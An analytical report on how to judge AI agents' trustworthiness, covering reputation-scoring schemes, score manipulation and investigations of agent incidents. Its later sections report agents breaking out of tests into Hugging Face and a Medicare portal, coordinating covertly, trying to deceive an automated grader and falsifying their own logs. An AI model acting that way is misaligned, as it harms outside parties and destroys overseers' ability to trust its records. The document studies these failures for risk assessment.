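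score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

The score determines what the agent may do. With a score of up to 40, it can only read data. From 41 to 70, it can also write data, but a human must approve high-risk actions. From 71 to 90, it can execute and modify. Above 90, it has full access, and humans review its actions only afterwards.

Suppose an agent has 100 on every dimension and its safety rating then falls to 50. Its score is

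0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 = 90.

The agent drops one tier but can still execute and modify. Even with a safety rating of zero, it would score 80 and keep those permissions. AWS therefore adds a separate safety floor, and an agent whose safety rating falls below it moves down immediately, however good its other ratings are.

AWS does not give a value for the floor, and the choice matters. *AgentAudit* (2026), which combines ten ratings into one score, similarly caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below. With a threshold that low, a safety rating of 50 would have no special effect.

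Fifty actions are also too few to reveal rare failures. By the 3/n rule, an agent with no failures in 50 actions could still have a failure rate of up to about 6%. An agent that mishandles one action in 1,000 would show no failures in a 50-action window about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). If it took 1,000 actions a day, each failure would drop out of the score after a little over an hour.

AWS supplements the formula with disguised test cases that the operator mixes into live traffic. It also caps the safety rating based on how often staff reject the agent's proposed actions, so a 30% rejection rate limits the rating to 70. These checks are sensible, but the operator controls them, along with the weights, records and grading, so the scheme is continuous but not independent. A bank could use it to decide how much freedom to give its own agent, but the bank's customers would have to trust the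 score without being able to check it.

### Scores for other parties to read

Several proposals would let outsiders look up an agent's score. Three are Internet-Drafts, working documents posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft expires after six months and, under the IETF's standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. These three are individual drafts, which carry no IETF endorsement. Two list "Standards Track" as their intended status, but that is only the author's aim.

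The first, *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026), proposes that an issuer calculate a score from 0 to 1, sign it and attach it to the agent's identity document. The October revision specifies the format, signature and timestamp but lets the issuer choose the formula and keep it private, as credit bureaus do. In the draft's example, four sub-scores average 0.825 but the total is 0.78, and a reader cannot work out how the issuer calculated the total. Hood does recommend that issuers publish their methods.

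The draft's timing rules do not fit together well. Hood recommends that a score be at most 30 seconds old when an agent makes a purchase. But if an issuer refreshed its scores every five minutes, the slowest rate he recommends for such agents, a score would be recent enough only a tenth of the time. The timestamp records when the issuer calculated the score, which could be long after the agent last did anything.

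AGTP-TRUST separately assigns each agent a tier for how well its identity has been verified. In both Hood's June version and the October version, any tier the operator declares in the identity document overrides the tier from the agent's registration. Servers then repeat the declared tier in their replies. A bank that read only those replies would be relying on the operator's own claim, so it should also check the registration.

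*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) ties an agent's spending limits to its score. A central Trust Authority gives equal weight to verified code, successful transactions, consistency, time in service and a lack of anomalies, then adjusts the total for recent conduct. An agent with a score below 20 cannot spend anything, while one with a score of 80 or more can spend up to $50,000 per transaction and $200,000 a day. Anyone can look up the total, but only the agent's owner can see the five parts, because an attacker could otherwise target the weakest one. This also prevents outsiders from checking the total.

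The third draft, Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, has an expiry date of 6 October 2026. It divides the work among more parties. Independent scanners measure an agent's behaviour and sign the results, and each party that deals with the agent calculates its own score from them. Without new results, the score T decays:

T(t) = T(t₀) × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

If a party chooses λ so that a score halves in a day, an agent at 0.9 falls below 0.7, the default threshold for trusted status, in about nine hours. This decay stops an old record from counting indefinitely. But the agent supplies the text that the independent scanners examine, and it passes on their signed results. A dishonest operator could have it send only harmless samples or withhold a bad result. By default, the draft allows two missing results before it adds a penalty.

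Ethereum's *ERC-8004* instead uses a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single organisation controls. It provides registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and validation of their work. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can post feedback about it. Commercial services such as AgentLair also score agents. *From 0 to 41* (Pico, 2026) describes AgentLair on the company's own site.

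| Scheme | Who records | Who grades | Who aggregates | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated autonomy | The operator | The operator's software | The operator | The operator, and anyone it shows the audit records |
| AGTP-TRUST | The issuer, from logs and outside reports | The issuer | The issuer | Anyone can verify the signature and age; checking the calculation requires the issuer's method and data |
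| Payment-trust draft | The Trust Authority | The Trust Authority | The Trust Authority | Anyone can see the total, and the agent's owner can see the parts |
| NBTP | The agent, which submits text | Independent scanners | Each party that deals with the agent | Those parties can repeat the calculation but not see what the agent left out |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who posts feedback | The same people | Whoever reads the feedback | Anyone can recompute an average, but usually not confirm that a task took place |
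| AgentLair | AgentLair's servers and the agents themselves | AgentLair | AgentLair | Anyone can look up the score, and AgentLair says its method is open to inspection |

### Consistency and good conduct

Several of these schemes reward an agent for being predictable. AgentLair weights consistency at 36%, restraint at 43% and transparency at 21%. Part of the consistency rating compares an agent's error rate over the past 7 days with its rate over the past 90, and Pico notes that a steady error rate scores better than a changing one, even if the steady rate is high. On this measure, a bank agent that charges the wrong fee in 10% of cases every week does better than one that has just improved from 10% to 2%.

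Pelto acknowledges a similar limit in NBTP, which measures how far an agent departs from its own past pattern. An agent that has always overstated what customers authorised would look normal. If nobody has validated the baseline, Pelto wants users to treat the output as a sign of risk, never as the only reason to exclude an agent.

AgentLair also treats near-perfect ratings as suspicious. It multiplies the total by 0.85 if all three ratings are above 95, and by 0.90 if they are just very similar. An agent with 94 on all three gets 84.6, while one with 96s gets 81.6. The rule may catch some manipulation, but it can also lower an agent's score for behaving slightly better.

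An agent's score can change even if the agent stays the same. The score for AgentLair's own agent, also called Pico, rose from 28 to 41 after the company fixed a mistake in how it checked its logs. The mistake had reduced the transparency rating to zero. The company reports a confidence of 0.999 in the new score, but that figure depends on the number of observations and doesn't account for mistakes like this one.

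An agent's score can also depend on what its operator pays AgentLair. Agents' reports about their own activity can raise their scores but never lower them, and agents on paid plans can gain more from these reports than agents on the free plan. Pico openly describes this as creating "upgrade pressure". A bank comparing two agents' scores would need to know which plan each operator was on.

### Fake raters

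Ratings from other parties avoid some of these problems if the raters are real. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains from its launch to 13 May 2026. They found that most registered agents were placeholders and that the feedback was of even poorer quality than the registrations. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and a working service.

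| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing the flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Manipulation is cheap partly because the contract accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

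(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. If an agent has n ratings that average m, an attacker who wants to raise the average to τ would need n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) fake ratings of 100, rounded up. For an agent with 20 ratings that average 85, reaching 90 takes 20 × 5/10 = 10 fake ratings. Most agents have far fewer ratings, and the median agent needed just one fake rating. On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, or 259 times the cost of that fake rating. The ratio shows that manipulation is cheap, but the sums are too small to show that anyone has profited much from it.

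Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original source of funds. This does not prove that one person controlled the accounts, because strangers can receive their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

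In the forum thread *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, one participant suggests that records on the blockchain could be sparse because more of the activity happens elsewhere. Some honest dealings may therefore leave no public trace, but a bank reading the feedback still couldn't tell a real customer from an invented one. The validation registry might eventually provide better evidence, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* reported in April 2026 that the registry was not yet in meaningful use.

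The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging all feedback and relies on outside services to filter it. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, capping each reviewer's influence and tying feedback to verified payments. The median resists fake ratings only while they are in the minority, but on Base 92.6% of the feedback came from flagged reviewers. Requiring a payment would help more, although a fraudster could pay his own agent from a second account and get most of the money back. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend that the cost of influencing a score rise with the amount of money that depends on it.

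### New names and patient fraud

An operator can also abandon an agent with a bad score and register a new one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are free, an online community has to distrust all newcomers, including the honest ones. AWS's rule that every agent starts in the lowest tier puts honest new agents at the same disadvantage.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the decision to cheat and restart. In simplified form, let G be the one-time gain from cheating, V the future profit under the present identity, V₀ the future profit after a restart, κ the cost of restarting, and S any deposit that the cheat forfeits. Cheating pays when

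G + V₀ − κ − S > V.

For example, suppose an agent earns its owner $1,000 a month, and a replacement would earn nothing for three months and $1,000 a month after that. Ignoring interest, the old identity is worth $3,000 more than a new one. If the owner can steal $5,000 and a new identity costs $10, the owner gains $1,990 by cheating. A $2,000 deposit would make cheating unprofitable, but honest owners would also have to tie up $2,000.

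A better reputation makes an agent's identity more valuable, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with larger sums, so it does not always reduce the temptation to steal. Gatta and colleagues find that whether reputation is enough to deter theft depends on factors such as how quickly an agent can recover under a new identity and how much of the money it handles it can take.

Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that an eBay seller's sales growth turned negative after the first bad rating, so reputation gave sellers something to lose. They also found that sellers received more bad ratings shortly before they left the site. Some of these sellers may have been exploiting a reputation they planned to abandon, although others may have been failing. A bank can't quickly change its name, so the risk of an abandoned reputation comes mainly from unknown agents that ask the bank's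 agent for money or data.

Fraudsters can also build a good record and then cheat once. To prevent this, Sharif's draft requires an agent to spend at least 7, 14 and 30 days at successive levels, a total of 51 days, before it reaches the top one. Each successful transaction adds half a point, up to 30 points, regardless of the payment's size. Sixty small payments could therefore raise an agent's score from 50 to 80, the threshold for spending $50,000 at a time.

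Payments between agents of the same developer earn no bonus, but a fraudster could register two developer accounts under different names. A payment of more than five times the agent's average counts as an anomaly and lowers the agent's score by five points, but the draft requires immediate blocking for only one of its listed anomalies, repeated payments close to the limit. Sharif concedes that a patient attacker could reach the top level after 60 days or more, and relies on the spending cap and additional audits to limit the damage.

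Other agents may become less careful as the record grows. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a cooperative game in which agents checked a teammate less often once it had proved reliable, and more often again if it later failed. Less checking isn't always a mistake, since the agent that formed trust fastest did best in every scenario with setbacks. But a single unchecked transaction is enough for a fraudster.

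### Records that describe an earlier agent

An accurate record can also become obsolete when the agent's prompt or model changes, as AWS acknowledges. Suppose the bank's agent has completed 10,000 actions without a failure, which would normally rule out a failure rate above 0.03%. If the developer replaced the model 50 actions ago, only those 50 are evidence about the current agent, and the upper bound on its failure rate goes back to about 6%.

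In AWS's scheme, any change that the operator makes to the prompt, configuration or tools triggers a new round of tests, but a silent model update by the provider would not. The old model's actions soon drop out of the 50-action window, but a window that short cannot detect rare failures. A long window can catch more of them, but it includes the old model's actions for longer. The bank would do better to look at scores from both windows and to ask when the model or instructions last changed.

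Under Sharif's draft, an agent that has been idle for 90 days loses 30 points but regains them as soon as it is active again, even though its model may have changed in the meantime. NBTP would probably detect a large change, because it compares recent behaviour with the agent's earlier pattern. But Pelto acknowledges that an operator could pass the entry test with one model and then run another, and calls this a fundamental limitation that frequent measurement can reduce but not remove.

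### Declared and observed capabilities

An agent may also do things its operator never said it could do. Agents that hand work to one another often rely on an agent card, a document listing what an agent can do and how to reach it. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, open-source software that compares the card with what the agent does in tests.

AgentTrust reads an agent's card and writes three kinds of request. Suppose a bank's agent declares only that it can look up current account fees. An ordinary request would be to look up this month's fee, and an out-of-scope request would be to book a restaurant. A near-miss request would be to refund the fee, which uses the same vocabulary but goes beyond what the card allows. Red Hat reports that violations are concentrated among near-miss requests.

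A language model grades the agent's replies from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's internal records, the software also checks which tools the agent used. This check can catch an agent that refuses a refund in its reply after calling an undeclared refund tool. Calling even one undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire score to zero. Using a declared tool for an out-of-scope request halves the score for that test. The software also flags an agent that answers from memory when it should have looked something up, such as a fee that may have changed since the model's training.

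The operator or an outsider can run these tests, but only someone with access to the records can check tool use. Red Hat acknowledges that the model grading the replies may share the agent's weaknesses, that the tests cover only single exchanges, and that the method works best for agents with few tools. An agent with dozens of tools might use a legitimate one that never came up in the ordinary requests, so it is hard to know what tool use is normal.

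A perfect result would also mean only that the agent stayed within its card. If the card says the agent can send transfers, sending one to the wrong account would not count as an undeclared capability. A vague card is easier to comply with than a precise one, so the bank should read the card before looking at the score.

### Whether scores predict misconduct

No published study appears to have tested whether an agent's reputation score predicts its later misconduct. Xiong and colleagues documented how people manipulate scores but left the resulting losses and other harm to future research.

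The nearest evidence comes from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), a language model graded three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. An agent's average grade had almost no correlation with its upvotes (r = 0.03). Three comments give only a rough average, but even if half of the variation in the averages were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.04. So upvotes on Moltbook apparently don't measure the quality that the model graded.

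The experiment compares two judgements of agents' comments, and neither measures later harm. Most low-scoring agents were lazy or self-promoting rather than malicious. The grader flagged only 18 attempts to plant hostile instructions among almost 15,000 comments, which would be too few for a useful test of whether scores identify dangerous agents in advance.

A proper test would record each agent's score on a set date and then count its confirmed failures over the following weeks. If high-scoring agents fail in 0.1% of actions and low-scoring agents in 0.2%, detecting the difference would take about 23,500 graded actions in each group, by the same formula as for changes in a model's failure rate.

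Permissions would complicate the comparison. In a scheme like AWS's, low-scoring agents can only read data, so high-scoring agents would cause nearly all the unauthorised transfers. The score could then look useless, or even harmful, although it had kept the worst agents away from customers' money. Researchers could avoid this by giving agents with different scores the same permissions on the same simulated tasks. Until someone does this, the bank has good reason to investigate an agent with a low score, but a high score is a poor substitute for an unfalsified log of executed actions.

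## Incident reports and outside investigations

An incident report describes one failure in detail, whereas a reputation score summarises many actions, most of them uneventful. The report often includes what tests, staff and monitoring had indicated beforehand, so the bank can use it to see how a failure happened despite the kinds of evidence in the risk officer's file.

One case shows that a failure is possible, but to learn how common it is, a reader also needs to know how many times it could have happened and did not. If exactly one failure occurred in a million independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million.

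People can also easily overrate the warnings that came before an incident. Once they know what went wrong, they can usually find someone who had doubts. How much weight those doubts deserved depends on how often people had similar doubts before launches that went well, which incident reports seldom cover.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that it withdrew a few days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the results of each pre-release check.

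| Check | What it indicated | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour, but no release test tracked sycophancy | Counted in favour |
| Live trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model | Counted in favour, and decided the matter |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Discounted |

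During hands-on testing, some testers worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to two sets of good quantitative results than to these concerns, and now says that was the wrong decision.

The live trial was probably a poor check for flattery. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's live trials use the same kind of ratings, so they could favour the same flattery that the training had produced. The bank would have this problem if it judged its agent by customers' ratings at the end of each chat, since customers may be happiest with an agent that wrongly agrees to waive a fee.

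In its early assessment, OpenAI suspects that several changes caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Its safety tests were also unlikely to catch it, because the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and live trials over the expert testers. That is a fair reading of this case, but it doesn't follow that testers' doubts should always block a release. If five of every 100 updates were bad, and testers doubted four of those five and about 20 of the 95 good ones, their doubts would be justified in four of 24 cases, or about 17%. Blocking all 24 might still be sensible, because delaying an update usually does much less harm than giving a bad one to 500 million people. OpenAI has not published figures like these. It had released only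 five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so even a complete record of its testers' doubts would be short.

OpenAI saw that something was wrong after two days of monitoring the live update. It changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring caught the problem quickly because the behaviour was common enough for ordinary users to notice.

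OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when live trial results are good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. The incident is still weak evidence about how often a bank's agent would do such a thing, because the agents were being evaluated and no customer had deployed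 them.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its own technical report, and METR published a report written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI's report describes several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its controls and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack began on 8 July.

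Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Decision-makers in the GPT-4o case had weighed the warning and overruled it, whereas this time the most important part of the warning had apparently not reached the leaders.

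Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that the public learned of the attack from the victim five days before it heard from the developer.

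### What the outside investigators added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a narrower subject than OpenAI's report, in more depth.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Investigators | OpenAI's staff, with outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research |
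| Time on site | Not applicable | Six days over three visits |
| Period covered | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, and almost entirely from 7 July |
| Main evidence | OpenAI's own systems and records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Subject | The security failure, OpenAI's response and its planned fixes | What the agents did, why they did it, how they cooperated and what they concealed |
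| Who could remove material | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms |

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the required answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Hiding the answers more carefully would address theft, but it would do little about agents that try to mislead a grader. METR also understands that OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack rested on a false assumption about the grading.

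According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 3.5% of the agents joined. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Neither percentage is a general rate of misbehaviour, because many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and were already looking for ways to cheat.

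About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR does not report how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so a bank that uses Sol can't tell from these percentages whether it is safer than the research model.

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have made a large difference. In a test it built after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. An automated review system also flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions when OpenAI applied it to the old transcripts. These results are relevant, but the bank would still need to know the remaining failure rate in its own harness. METR did not check OpenAI's claims, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its agreed scope and it did not see OpenAI's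 report before publication.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood could investigate, and agreed with them on seven questions. Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), notes that the period was restricted and that OpenAI's own report leaves out the instructions the company gave the agents. METR's report describes those instructions in general terms and confirms that they made the limits of the task clear.

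The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also limited METR to publishing 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company included more than 100. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

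METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. Its investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and METR acknowledges that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but the report's tone may be a little kinder than it would have been if METR had not needed OpenAI's cooperation.

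The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much broader one, and METR substantially revised its report. To check the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the additional records, but a less cooperative company could have withheld them.

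There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not catch Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

METR could not investigate some of the questions that matter most to a bank, so it remains unknown whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had listed all three questions in a July post on what outside investigations should cover. The Decoder reports that METR wants systematic, independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents. To find a root cause, investigators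 would probably need to run the model themselves and study its training. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

Other companies have set tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators. But a right of veto weakens the evidence even when nobody uses it, because readers might never learn that a vetoed review existed, and the reviewers who did publish could all truthfully report that the company had not interfered.

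### Falsified logs

In the outside report, METR found clear signs in about 7% of the transcripts that agents had falsified parts of their own records. This finding affects almost every kind of evidence. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people. It could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

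A developer's monitoring of its own traffic, researchers' checks of forecasts against production, and reputation scores all depend on accurate logs. If an agent can alter its log, its failures may be missing from all three.

The arithmetic of rare failures changes too. Suppose the bank reviews the logs of n tasks and finds no failures, but the agent may have falsified a share q of those logs. In the worst case, every falsified log hides a failure, and the upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly

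q + 3/n.

With 1,000 tasks and a q of 7%, the bound is 7.3% instead of 0.3%. Reviewing more logs would reduce the 0.3% but not the 7%. The bank should not use 7% as an estimate for its own agent, because the figure comes from agents that were trying to cheat on a test without the usual safeguards. But it still needs a reason to believe q is close to zero.

The best reason to trust the record would be that the agent cannot change it. The bank's payment system records every transfer separately, and the agent should have no permission to edit those records. Staff can then compare them with the agent's log, and any transfer that appears in only one needs an explanation. For actions that don't move money, such as reading a customer's file, the bank would need a similar record from the database that holds the file.

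METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities are a reason to protect logs better, but they don't show that agents have already exploited them.

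### The Australian Medicare portal

The GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack became known quickly because people outside OpenAI noticed them. Nobody outside the company appears to have noticed when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

The agent's task, in an internal test, was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November 2026. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public.

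The government therefore learned of the breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. OpenAI was responsible for only part of the later delay. Staff at Services Australia found the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The harm may have been small, but the case shows how much the public record depends on the developer. A risk officer who searched for incidents on 1 September would have found nothing about the Medicare incident, although OpenAI had known about it for almost three weeks.

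Delays like this make counts of recent incidents too low. If incidents happened at a steady rate and each became known after 83 days, a count covering the past 90 days would include only those from the first seven days, or about 8% of the total. A developer could appear to have become much safer only because its latest failures were not yet public.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to learn more before contacting those affected, but had since learned to notify them even with partial information. Checking first is reasonable, since a mistaken report could alarm people needlessly, but Services Australia could have started its own investigation in August if OpenAI had told it what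 was still uncertain.

Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found it only when, after the Hugging Face incident, it searched old test and training runs. By the time of the hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

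The search covered billions of runs, so such incidents could be rarer than one in ten million. A failure that rare would probably not appear in a benchmark or a replay of a million conversations, but a developer that runs billions of tests can still affect more than 100 organisations.

There are some signs of improvement. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours, after it had begun to monitor training in real time. This is only one case, and the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time. OpenAI has told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. Without waiting for a law, the bank can write a notification deadline into its contract and ask its supplier when it learned of each past incident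 and when it told those affected.

### METR's collection of incidents

With enough reports, readers can look for patterns that a single case can't show. The largest effort of this kind by an outside evaluator began with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR gathered incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, and by June 2026 the collection had 44. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives their sources:

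| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the pilot that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

METR believes most of the 24 incidents from public documents occurred in real use, though much of that use could have been inside the companies. It left out tests designed to provoke misconduct. A language model searched the public documents, and METR kept every incident they described in enough detail. The 18 incidents from METR's own tests are the ones it found most interesting after quickly reviewing more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

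The table could easily mislead someone comparing developers. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public incidents, and Google and Meta for none, probably because Anthropic describes more incidents in its system cards. A bank that chose the supplier with the fewest entries could therefore be favouring a developer for disclosing less. The same problem affects comparisons between models. Thirteen of the incidents involve Claude Mythos Preview and one involves Claude Opus 4.6, but the collection does not show how much anyone had used either model or how thoroughly Anthropic had searched for incidents.

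Public databases that rely on news coverage have a different bias. The AI Incident Database lists 12 reports for the Hugging Face case, but the number of reports reflects how much attention a case received and is a poor measure of how serious it was.

METR's collection is more useful for studying what misconduct looks like. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents combined deception with overreach, METR's term for an agent knowingly exceeding its permitted scope. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. The falsified records from July make that conclusion less reassuring for newer agents. METR also warns that companies may have withheld or missed much more severe incidents.

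At the Australian hearing, Anthropic testified that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. But it disclosed other incidents in October, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to submit a false tip about a murder. In others, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considers these less serious than its earlier incidents and says their real effects were minimal. The Trump administration has since told AI companies to notify anyone their models affect.

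Outside investigators have covered fewer incidents than Anthropic has disclosed. METR published a long study of Anthropic's internal AI research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from its work on the hacking incidents. METR's list of publications up to that date includes no report on Anthropic's incidents, so for most of them the bank has only Anthropic's own account.

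## Who should control the scoring pipeline

METR and Redwood graded the behaviour of OpenAI's agents independently, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and had a say in what they could investigate and publish. Factories in India provide the best causal evidence on whether it matters who controls each of the six steps from behaviour to score.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 233 of 473 plants, picked at random. In 2009 and 2010 they made four changes for these plants:

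- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days later.
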